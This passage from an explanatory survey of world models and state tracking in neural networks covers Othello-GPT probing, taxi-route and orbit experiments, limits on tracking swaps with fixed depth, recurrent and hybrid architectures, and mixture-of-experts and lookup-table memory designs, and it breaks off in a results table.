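Good prediction is not enough to show that a model simulates a game, because it can be too easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end.

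### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token represented the square where a disc was placed, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

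The network could not have stored the games. It has about 25 million parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it has room for 4.5 bits per game, and the choice among the four possible opening moves takes two of those bits. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with one particular opening of the four, and its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

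A probe with one hidden layer could read the board from Othello-GPT's activity, misclassifying only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer. On an untrained network, it misclassified about 25 per cent. Simpler linear probes always misclassified at least 20 per cent, so the more flexible probe could have been computing some of the board itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by testing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A linear probe got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked both versions against stricter baselines and found that knowing where discs had landed was enough to explain the linear probe's accuracy on black and white, but not on "mine" and "theirs".

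To test whether the network uses its internal board to predict moves, Li and colleagues flipped one disc on it. They adjusted the network's activity from a middle layer onwards until the probe read the altered board, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that were legal on that board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have stored an answer from its training data. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, adding a vector for "mine" or "theirs" at each layer.

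### A board built from local rules

A person following the game would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this for 60 moves in a row, because it has only eight layers and its early layers can't use the board that later layers computed at the previous move. At each move it has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves so far.

Interpretability researchers who studied the network's internals in 2024 concluded that it probably does this with a bag of heuristics. One neuron, for example, follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and rules in later layers then correct it. Hundreds of other neurons each respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers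 could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm.

These heuristics resemble the narrow rules that pretrained models use for addition, and they are compatible with the earlier results. The probes and edits show that the network represents a board and uses it, while the heuristics describe how it computes the board. Computing the board this way takes many rules, because each region needs its own. A larger board would need more of them, whereas a program for Othello could apply one flipping rule everywhere.

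The network also doesn't always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. This became more common towards the end, when a simpler rule may be enough because most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so the shortcuts seem to supplement the board rather than replace it.

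### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues studied updating more closely, using taxi rides between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

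All three networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and a linear probe could read the current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time. The researchers then applied a stricter test, which they call sequence compression, to check whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one.

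| Training routes | Parameters | Training tokens | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 120 million | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest in traffic | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The two networks trained on efficient routes therefore gave good directions only while the driver followed them. The random-walk network handled detours well, and 74 per cent of its routes were still valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns.

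Even so, when Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from the network's routes, the result was strange. They added a false street only when a route could not follow the real ones, but some streets still ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

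The compression score of 0.50 is less bad than it looks. The test samples 30 complete continuations and counts a failure if even one turn in any of them is acceptable after the first route but not the second. If a continuation averages 50 turns, disagreement on about one turn in 2,000 would produce a score of 0.50. When the test covered only the next turn, the network scored 100 per cent.

A network could also have an accurate map but misjudge its position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the random-walk network's internals and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. The errors would then come from the mechanisms that track the network's position on the map and choose its route from there. Routes alone cannot separate these explanations, because a network with an accurate map will also produce impossible streets if it is consistently wrong about which corner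 it is at.

### Why random data produce better maps

Othello shows the same effect of training data. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 tournament games between expert players. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. On Vafa and colleagues' compression test, this network scored 0.00 and the one trained on random games scored 0.98. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the expert-game network completed 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, while the random-game network completed 97 per cent.

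The scoring method causes part of the gap in compression scores. A move counts as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, so a network that has learned to avoid bad moves can appear to treat them as illegal even when they are legal. The detours are a fairer comparison because the network can pick any legal move.

The amount of data is a more serious complication, since there were almost 180 times as many random games as expert ones. Among the taxi networks, the one trained on routes in traffic had 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route network and 14 times as many training tokens, yet it handled detours no better. The random-walk network had the same number of parameters as the traffic network and less than three times as much data, and it handled detours almost perfectly. The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount, although nobody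 has compared random and traffic routes using equal amounts of data.

A plausible reason is that efficient drivers bound for the same destination approach a given corner from only a few sides, so a network can predict their turns with rules tied to familiar routes. It can mostly do this without representing the corner as the same place when someone arrives from an unusual side. Random walkers arrive from every direction, so a shared representation of the corner is useful whichever way they come. In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction is an exact list of the legal moves.

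Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, put this in terms of the *causal state*, the smallest summary of the past that is enough for the best possible predictions. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

If two histories leave the real system in different states, but the difference never affects the data, training gives a network no reason to separate them.

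To test the idea, Brodjian and colleagues kept the network the same and simplified the rules of Othello. They flipped one disc on the network's internal board and scored its predictions from −1 (matching the old board) to +1 (matching the new one). Under the standard rules, edits with a linear probe scored +0.82. When players could place a disc next to any of their own, discs flipped much less often and the score fell to +0.35. It fell to −0.23 when the researchers also removed flipping. With the usual placement rule but no flipping, each square ends up the same colour in every game, and the score was −0.95.

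A linear probe could read the board almost perfectly in all four games. In the last game it could do this even from an untrained network, because the occupied squares reveal the colours. When the rules are simple, then, being able to read the board from a network is weak evidence that the network simulates the game.

Changing the task can also push a network towards a fuller state. In a second environment, networks received a row of pixels showing two moving discs. Probes could read the discs' positions, but edits based on them failed. The viewpoint was then changed from frame to frame, and the network had to fix its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so that state had to serve every possible view. In the eight-pixel version, the score for linear edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

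### Orbits without gravity

We can predict a planet's path in more than one way. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses.

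Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics as well, they used a transfer test called an *inductive bias probe*. (Unlike the probes above, it doesn't read the network's activity.)

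The idea is that a network's guesses from very little data reveal what it treats as similar. For Othello, the researchers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured two things on other positions:

R = P(same answer | same board)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

after rescaling both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that relies on the board should give two move lists the same answer if they lead to the same board, and should not consistently do so if they lead to different ones. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers compared the network's guesses with those of a simple model that had direct access to masses, positions and velocities. The orbit network often treated similar states as different and different states as similar.

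The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. For our solar system, its predictions were poor even after it had trained on 1 per cent of the true values. For a larger collection of systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When given predictions from the simple model with access to the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

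*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to how the data entered the network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from the data which ones are close. It had learned this only roughly. A linear readout of the coordinates from the vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network is unlikely to learn an inverse-square law if it can't represent distance accurately.

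In a simpler task with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this internal map followed

1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the vectors longer hardly helped beyond eight numbers.

When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, the result depended on how many past positions the network was given. With the previous 100, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first network seems to fit a curve to the whole path and continue it, while the second seems to compute a force and take one step forward, which is much closer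 to simulation. But the first predicted better, because a long history averages out noise, so ordinary training for accuracy would favour it. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the force representation or repeat the fine-tuning test, so they have shown only that these quantities can be read from the networks.

### Scoring the systems

| Network | Readable state | Causal use | Correct updating | Transfer |
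|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | Partly |
| Othello, expert games | Mostly | Unclear | No | Not tested |
| Taxis, efficient routes | Mostly | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Taxis, random walks | Yes | Unclear | Mostly | Not tested |
| Orbits, binned coordinates | Partly | Not tested | Only on ordinary orbits | No |
| Orbits, last two positions | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

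Othello-GPT trained on random games comes closest to simulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits it with evidence at three levels: legal play, a readable board and successful edits. But on a strict reading of the definition, it falls short because it rebuilds the board at every move instead of carrying it forward. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) says a world model should ideally be a homomorphism. Here, that means making a move and then reading the network's board should give the same result as reading the board and then making the move. This standard doesn't depend on how the network computes each board, so Othello-GPT can meet it.

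Vafa and colleagues ran two experiments on a larger Othello transformer, with mixed results on transfer. On the inductive bias probe, the network scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, while the same network without training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to merge different boards that had the same legal moves. But training on games helped a great deal when the researchers fine-tuned the network on real questions about the board. It raised accuracy on which colour had more discs from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. The trained network evidently had useful information about the board, but did not use all of it when generalising from 100 arbitrary labels.

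### Architecture, size and large language models

Transformers did worse than some other designs on the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to follow a marker moving left and right among five positions. The transformer scored 0.48 for R, compared with 0.78 for an LSTM and 0.62 for the more recent Mamba-2. Both of these are recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next, and this suits the task. All five designs did well with very few positions and worse as the number grew. In Othello the order was less clear, and the transformer beat the LSTM on all three new questions about the board.

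There is less evidence on size. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research found that the board could be read linearly even from a network with one layer and one attention head, and that the representation grew stronger with depth. Brodjian and colleagues cite the same research as finding that edits to this representation can fail in shallow networks even when the board can be read accurately. Extra layers may therefore help a network use the board more than they help it represent the board. Once a model is large enough to predict almost perfectly, the causal-state argument gives no reason to expect that more parameters alone will make its simulation more faithful. More varied data, or tasks that depend on more of the state, should help more.

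Large language models are trained on far more varied data, but few studies have applied these tests to them. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Here the compression test checks whether a model allows the same further clues after two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements open. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. Llama 3 scored 0.18 with 8 billion parameters and 0.25 with 70 billion, a difference within the margin of error. Its score for telling different situations apart rose more clearly, from 0.23 to 0.57.

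Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Within one solar system, the masses stay the same, so each missing value was a constant divided by the squared distance from the sun. Most of the answers were still poor. All these models are now well behind the best available. Both experiments judged only the models' written answers, and a model could have learned Newton's law but failed to apply it to the unlabelled numbers.

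## Following a changing state with a fixed number of layers

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board move by move, and every transformer has the same problem when it answers without writing out any steps. A program or a story can contain thousands of changes, and the network has at most about a hundred layers to process them.

Researchers study the problem with a version of the shell game. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps two at a time, and the model has to give the final order. There are ten possible swaps and 120 possible orders.

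### Three ways to find the final order

Suppose the cups start as ABCDE and we swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, then 4 and 5. A network could have memorised that this sequence ends in CBAED, which would be lookup. But there are 10ᵀ sequences of T swaps, so a table for 20 swaps would need 10²⁰ entries.

The network could instead keep the current order and update it after each swap: BACDE, BCADE, CBADE, CBAED. This is simulation, because the internal variables stand for the cups and change when the cups move. But the updates have to happen one after another, which takes a transformer about one layer per swap.

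A faster method combines the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 1 to position 3, and the cups in positions 2 and 3 one place to the left. The last two exchange positions 1 and 2, and positions 4 and 5. Combining these two results gives a single rearrangement that exchanges positions 1 and 3, and positions 4 and 5, turning ABCDE into CBAED. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, eight take three, and T swaps take about log₂ T, so a thousand swaps need only ten rounds.

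Pairing is an algorithm because it works on sequences that were not in the network's training data. It is not simulation, because its variables describe rearrangements rather than the cups themselves, and the order of the cups after the third swap, for example, need not appear in the calculation.

### Which systems allow a shortcut

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied methods like pairing for all *automata*, systems with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

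qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

An automaton updates its state at each step t by q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where q is the state, σ is the latest event and δ is the rule. "Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proved that a transformer can reproduce any automaton for T steps with a number of layers proportional to log T, without being unreasonably wide.

Some automata need even fewer layers. To work out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, a network only has to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. One layer can do this, because attention can add up information from every position at once. The number of layers can stay fixed, however long the sequence, if the automaton is *solvable*. Roughly, this means it can be built from counters that wrap round, like a clock, and memory cells that events can overwrite. An automaton that tracks cups as they are rearranged is solvable with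 up to four cups, but not with five.

Transformers can learn such shortcuts through training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 events. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to work. For every automaton, including the one for five objects, the best network scored above 99 per cent on new sequences of the same length. More complex automata needed deeper networks. Training was unstable, so each reported score is the best of about 20 runs.

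The networks did much worse on unfamiliar data. In the light-switch task, half the events in training were flips on average, and accuracy fell when the test sequences had a different proportion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counts the flips but has learned whether a count is odd or even only for familiar counts. If so, the shortcut contains a small lookup table with no entries for unfamiliar counts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, being recurrent, remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

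### Why five cups defeat a fixed number of layers

The limit for five cups comes from circuit complexity theory. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth stays fixed as the input grows, their gates can count, and their size grows only moderately. NC¹ is the class that circuits of simpler gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In 1986, David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Later work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

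So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrary rearrangements of five cups over sequences of unlimited length. Complexity theorists widely believe that they do differ, but no one has proved it.

The theorem concerns an unlimited number of swaps. If each layer completed one round of pairing, 20 layers could handle about a million swaps, so the theorem doesn't explain why a large transformer fails on a few dozen. Running the same layers repeatedly would add rounds, but the depth would still be limited, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out.

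### What trained transformers do

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied Pythia and GPT-2 models that they had trained to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. They ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first rearrangement. At a single layer, they then replaced the copy's activations for all tokens up to some point with those from the original sequence. If this restored the original answer, the answer still depended on information from those tokens at that layer.

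Step-by-step updating and pairing should give different results. With pairing, each layer combines stretches twice as long as those in the layer before, so the opening stretch that the final answer no longer depends on should grow exponentially from layer to layer. The team found this pattern, and the share of orders that could be read with probes also grew roughly exponentially with depth. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

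Some models also tracked parity, which is whether the order is "even" or "odd", as a heuristic. Every swap changes the parity, so knowing it rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. These models computed parity in their early layers and used a form of pairing to choose among the remaining orders. They usually did worse on long sequences than models that relied on pairing alone, though both kinds failed abruptly at some length, usually close to the training length.

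Model size had little effect on which method a model learned. Pythia models usually learned plain pairing if they had been pretrained on text and the parity method if they started from random parameters. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods with or without pretraining, and sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which one a model learned. Li and colleagues caution that other, similar methods could also produce their test results. They also trained the models specifically on this task, so the models may follow events in ordinary text differently.

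### Layers that carry a state forward

Recurrent networks carry their state forward and so avoid the depth problem, but older designs such as the LSTM are slow to train because they must process tokens one at a time. State-space models, which include S4 and Mamba, use a simpler update that computers can calculate for many tokens in parallel:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here h is the state, x is the input, and the matrix A determines what happens to the old state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers, even though this update looks like step-by-step simulation.

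The reason is the matrix A, which S4 keeps the same for every token. In Mamba, A changes with the token but is diagonal, so it can scale each number in the state but cannot move a number to another position. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, whereas swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from swapping 2 and 3 first. Fixed-depth circuits can compute the matrix products that either model needs, so both stay within TC⁰.

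In experiments on rearrangements of five objects, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew. A traditional recurrent network needed only one layer, as did a version of S4 whose whole transition matrix depended on the token. Transformers, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for a problem with the same number of possible states that was solvable in the group-theory sense. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether these designs could not express a fixed-depth solution or training had failed to find one.

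Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, removed part of the limit with a small change to DeltaNet, a recurrent design that multiplies its state by

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length one computed from the token, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 3 and 7, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the result is (5, 5), so the network has lost track of which number was where. With β = 2, the result is (7, 3), which is a swap. The matrix multiplies the difference between the two numbers by 1 − β, its eigenvalue in that direction, and a swap requires this factor to be −1. Grazzi and colleagues therefore let β go up to 2.

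After this change, DeltaNet with one layer fully learned to track swaps of five objects, while the original version, even with five layers, worked only slightly beyond the training length. But a single update can perform only one swap, and some rearrangements of five objects need four swaps. When each token stood for an arbitrary rearrangement, every model failed before 30 steps. Mamba did poorly even on single swaps, with or without negative eigenvalues, because its matrices were still diagonal.

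### Hybrid models

A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it cannot hold an arbitrarily long list. Attention can look back at any earlier token, which makes it good at retrieving items from the prompt. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) found that on copying and recall tasks, small hybrids could outperform models of a single type with up to six times as many parameters.

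In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a task that requires both tracking a changing state and looking up an item. A short program stores a long list of zeros and ones, assigns each of five variables a position in the list, and swaps the variables' positions many times. The model must then give the digit at one variable's final position. Transformers and purely recurrent networks got worse as the task grew, while a hybrid stayed almost perfect. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 per cent at the longest length, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

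The team then trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters that closely matches Olmo 3 7B except that three-quarters of its layers are recurrent. It reached the same score as Olmo 3 on the MMLU exam questions with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues project from smaller models that this advantage will grow with size. A transformer would need about 1.3 times as much text as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. They suggest that the hybrid can learn more of the many small tasks in ordinary text, but these may not include swap-like tasks. Tracking variables should be most useful on code, where Olmo Hybrid scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 after the main stage of pretraining and slightly higher after further training.

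*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested this more directly with StateBench, a set of problems about changing variables. In the easiest problems, variables never change after they are set. Harder problems give variables new values, still harder ones add to their existing values, and the hardest swap variables.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on these problems, using up to 256 changes, and the architectures differed much as the theory predicts. Recurrent and hybrid models solved the three easier kinds almost perfectly at up to 64,000 changes. On swaps, recurrent models with negative eigenvalues worked at up to about ten times the training length, while those without them failed on sequences longer than those in training. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. But recurrent models without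 negative eigenvalues succeeded at repeated addition, which earlier theory had suggested they could not do. The paper shows that rounding in a computer's arithmetic can make some such tasks possible.

Pretraining on ordinary text did not produce the same ability. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid scored at chance on swaps at every length tested, in all six formats. Olmo Hybrid's layers can represent a swap exactly, and similar layers learn to do so from suitable examples, so its failure must come from training. Olmo Hybrid's greater efficiency therefore did not come from a general ability to track swaps.

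### Writing the state down

A transformer can also get around its fixed depth by writing out the state, here the new order, after each swap. That text becomes part of its input, so the next update starts again from the first layer and the number of layers no longer limits the number of updates. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained to write intermediate states, and to attend mostly to recent tokens, stayed accurate on longer sequences.

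*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models on tracking the order of four lettered boxes as they swap places. The models either wrote the full order after each swap or gave only the final answer. To find out whether the answer depended on the written steps, Xin replaced one written order with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. The table shows the results for the post-trained Qwen3 models. Guessing would score 4.2 per cent.

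| Parameters | Correct without steps, 4 or more swaps | Correct with steps, 24 swaps | Followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4.3% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 5.0% | 44.7% | 85.4% |
| 4 billion | 4.8% | 85.0% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 5.1% | 69.3% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 3.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The largest model meets the main tests for simulation when it writes out its steps. Anyone can read the state, the model updates it correctly, and changing the state changes the answer. But the state is in the text rather than in the network's activity. Larger models were much better at this written simulation but no better at tracking four or more swaps internally. With only two swaps, the 14-billion-parameter model was right 58 per cent of the time without writing anything.

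Four boxes are a solvable case, so a fixed number of layers could in principle track them for any number of swaps. The models' failure at four swaps therefore reflects what they learned, not the limit for five cups. The small models also scored low for following the altered step partly because they track the boxes poorly, and a model that cannot track the boxes will not continue correctly from any order. When Xin counted only problems in which the model's own earlier steps were correct, the smallest model still followed the altered step only 43.5 per cent of the time.

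Even when the model writes the state down, it must still look up the next swap in the prompt at every step. This is harder when the same swap appears many times in a row. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) tests formats with "signposts", markers that help the model find its place in the list.

Long sequences are still difficult for commercial models. StateBench tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All four did well when variables only received new values, but they fell to chance on repeated addition and swaps once the problems reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Accumulated errors could explain much of this, since an error in one order carries into every later one. A model that gets each update right 99.99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 updates without a mistake.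 *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which tests twelve models on tasks such as rearrangement puzzles up to 60 moves deep, argues that beyond some point a model needs to hand the work to an external tool, which for the cups could be a program of a few lines.

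## Adding experts and lookup tables to the network

A longer computation needs more layers or more written steps, but storing more facts only needs more parameters. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every parameter helps process every token, so extra storage slows down every prediction. Two designs avoid this slowdown. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward layer with many alternatives, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A lookup table stores vectors, and the network reads only a few rows per token.

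Both designs separate a model's total parameters, which limit how much it can store, from its active parameters, which determine how much it computes per token. Researchers can therefore add storage while holding computation fixed, and see which skills improve.

### Experts and memorisation

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, argue that experts help memorisation more than reasoning. Their theoretical argument uses the simple task of deciding whether a graph (a set of points, some of them linked) has a point linked to both the start and the destination. For example, if Ann knows Bob and Dina, and Ed knows Dina and Fay, then Dina connects Ann to Ed.

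Suppose one part of the prompt lists the points linked to the start and another lists the points linked to the destination. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to condense both lists into a single vector before the feed-forward part can compare them. The width this vector needs grows almost in proportion to the number of points. If the vector is too narrow, information is lost before it reaches the experts, and adding more experts cannot recover it.

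A dense model can use the same number of parameters to widen its layers instead of adding experts. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a model with 64 experts is about an eighth as wide as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. With enough experts, the model becomes too narrow to answer the question, while the dense model still can.

Memorisation works out differently. Suppose a network has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random sequences. A dense network needs about n parameters, all of them active. With K experts, the router can divide the sequences so that each expert memorises about n/K of them, and the number of active parameters is roughly

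n/K + Km

where m is the width and Km is the size of the router. For a million sequences, a width of 100 and 100 experts, this comes to about 20,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The total is still about a million, so experts reduce the computation but not the storage.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. The models had 8 to 64 experts and used two for each token. The first task was to memorise a phone book of up to 3 million invented names and numbers. Models with experts memorised as many entries as dense models with the same total number of parameters, and one with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model ten times that size. The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 points. Extra experts did not consistently help with this task,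 and accuracy depended on the number of active parameters.

The results were similar for 20-layer language models trained on about 65 billion tokens. Models with experts matched dense models of the same total size on tests of world knowledge, but scored lower on common sense and mathematics. The larger models with experts also showed a bigger gap in performance between mathematics problems from their training data and new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more.

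A dense model of the same total size does far more computation per token, though, so for a fixed computing budget it is more useful to compare models with the same number of active parameters. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison of this kind, between a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion. Both had 3.8 billion active parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The mixture of experts scored 48.8 per cent on TriviaQA's factual questions, compared with 33.0 per cent for the dense model. It also scored higher on GSM8K's school word problems (58.4 per cent compared with 35.5) and on MATH, a harder set (28.3 compared with 15.2).

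Mathematics gained proportionally more than trivia, so experts help with more than recall. This doesn't contradict the finding about equal totals, because a dense model with 27 billion parameters might have done better still. The gain in mathematics also doesn't show that the experts improved the model's reasoning procedures. Mathematics requires stored formulas and number facts too, and Merullo and colleagues damaged a model's arithmetic by removing weights that most text seldom uses.

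### Fetching a vector for the last few tokens

An expert is still a small feed-forward layer, and the router's choice depends on the context. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University designed a module called Engram that is much closer to a plain lookup table.

One argument for adding lookup tables is that ordinary transformers waste layers on working out fixed phrases. In an example from earlier research, a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, its first three layers represent a country, the next two represent a royal title, and only the sixth represents Diana. A table could supply a vector for the whole phrase in one step.

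Engram first merges tokens that differ only in things like capital letters or a leading space, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. Engram then treats the last two tokens and the last three tokens as separate phrases.

A table with a row for every possible phrase would be far too large, since about 99,000 distinct tokens make nearly 10 billion pairs and about 10¹⁵ triples. Engram therefore uses hashing, a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns any phrase into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row, so Engram has eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own hash function. Two phrases that share a row in one table will probably have different rows in the others. The module fetches one vector from each of the 16 tables and joins them into a single vector, e.

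This vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so it may not suit the context. Engram computes a key k and a value v from e, and compares the key with the network's running vector h:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here d is the width of the network, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and both h and k are first scaled to a standard size. The module multiplies the value by the gate α, blends in a little from neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the running vector. If the fetched content doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and little of the content is added. In the trained model, α rose at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way".

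The stored vectors are trained along with the rest of the network. A later layer still has to turn the vector for "Alexander the Great" into an answer such as a birthplace or a date. Because row numbers depend only on the tokens, a program can fetch the rows in advance from a computer's ordinary memory. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table with 100 billion parameters this way, the model ran at most 2.8 per cent slower.

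### Dividing parameters between experts and a table

When the total number of parameters is fixed, a larger table leaves fewer for the experts. Cheng and colleagues trained models with about 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, a tenth of them active, and varied how the inactive ones were split between experts and the table. Loss was lowest when 75 to 80 per cent went to experts. Models with only 40 per cent in experts did about as well as those with no table. In the larger model, the best split lowered loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, a drop of about 0.02 bits per token.

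A larger test started with the 27-billion-parameter mixture of experts and moved 5.7 billion parameters from experts to a lookup table, cutting the number of routed experts per layer from 72 to 55. The total size, active parameters and training data stayed the same.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, facts about lesser-known subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
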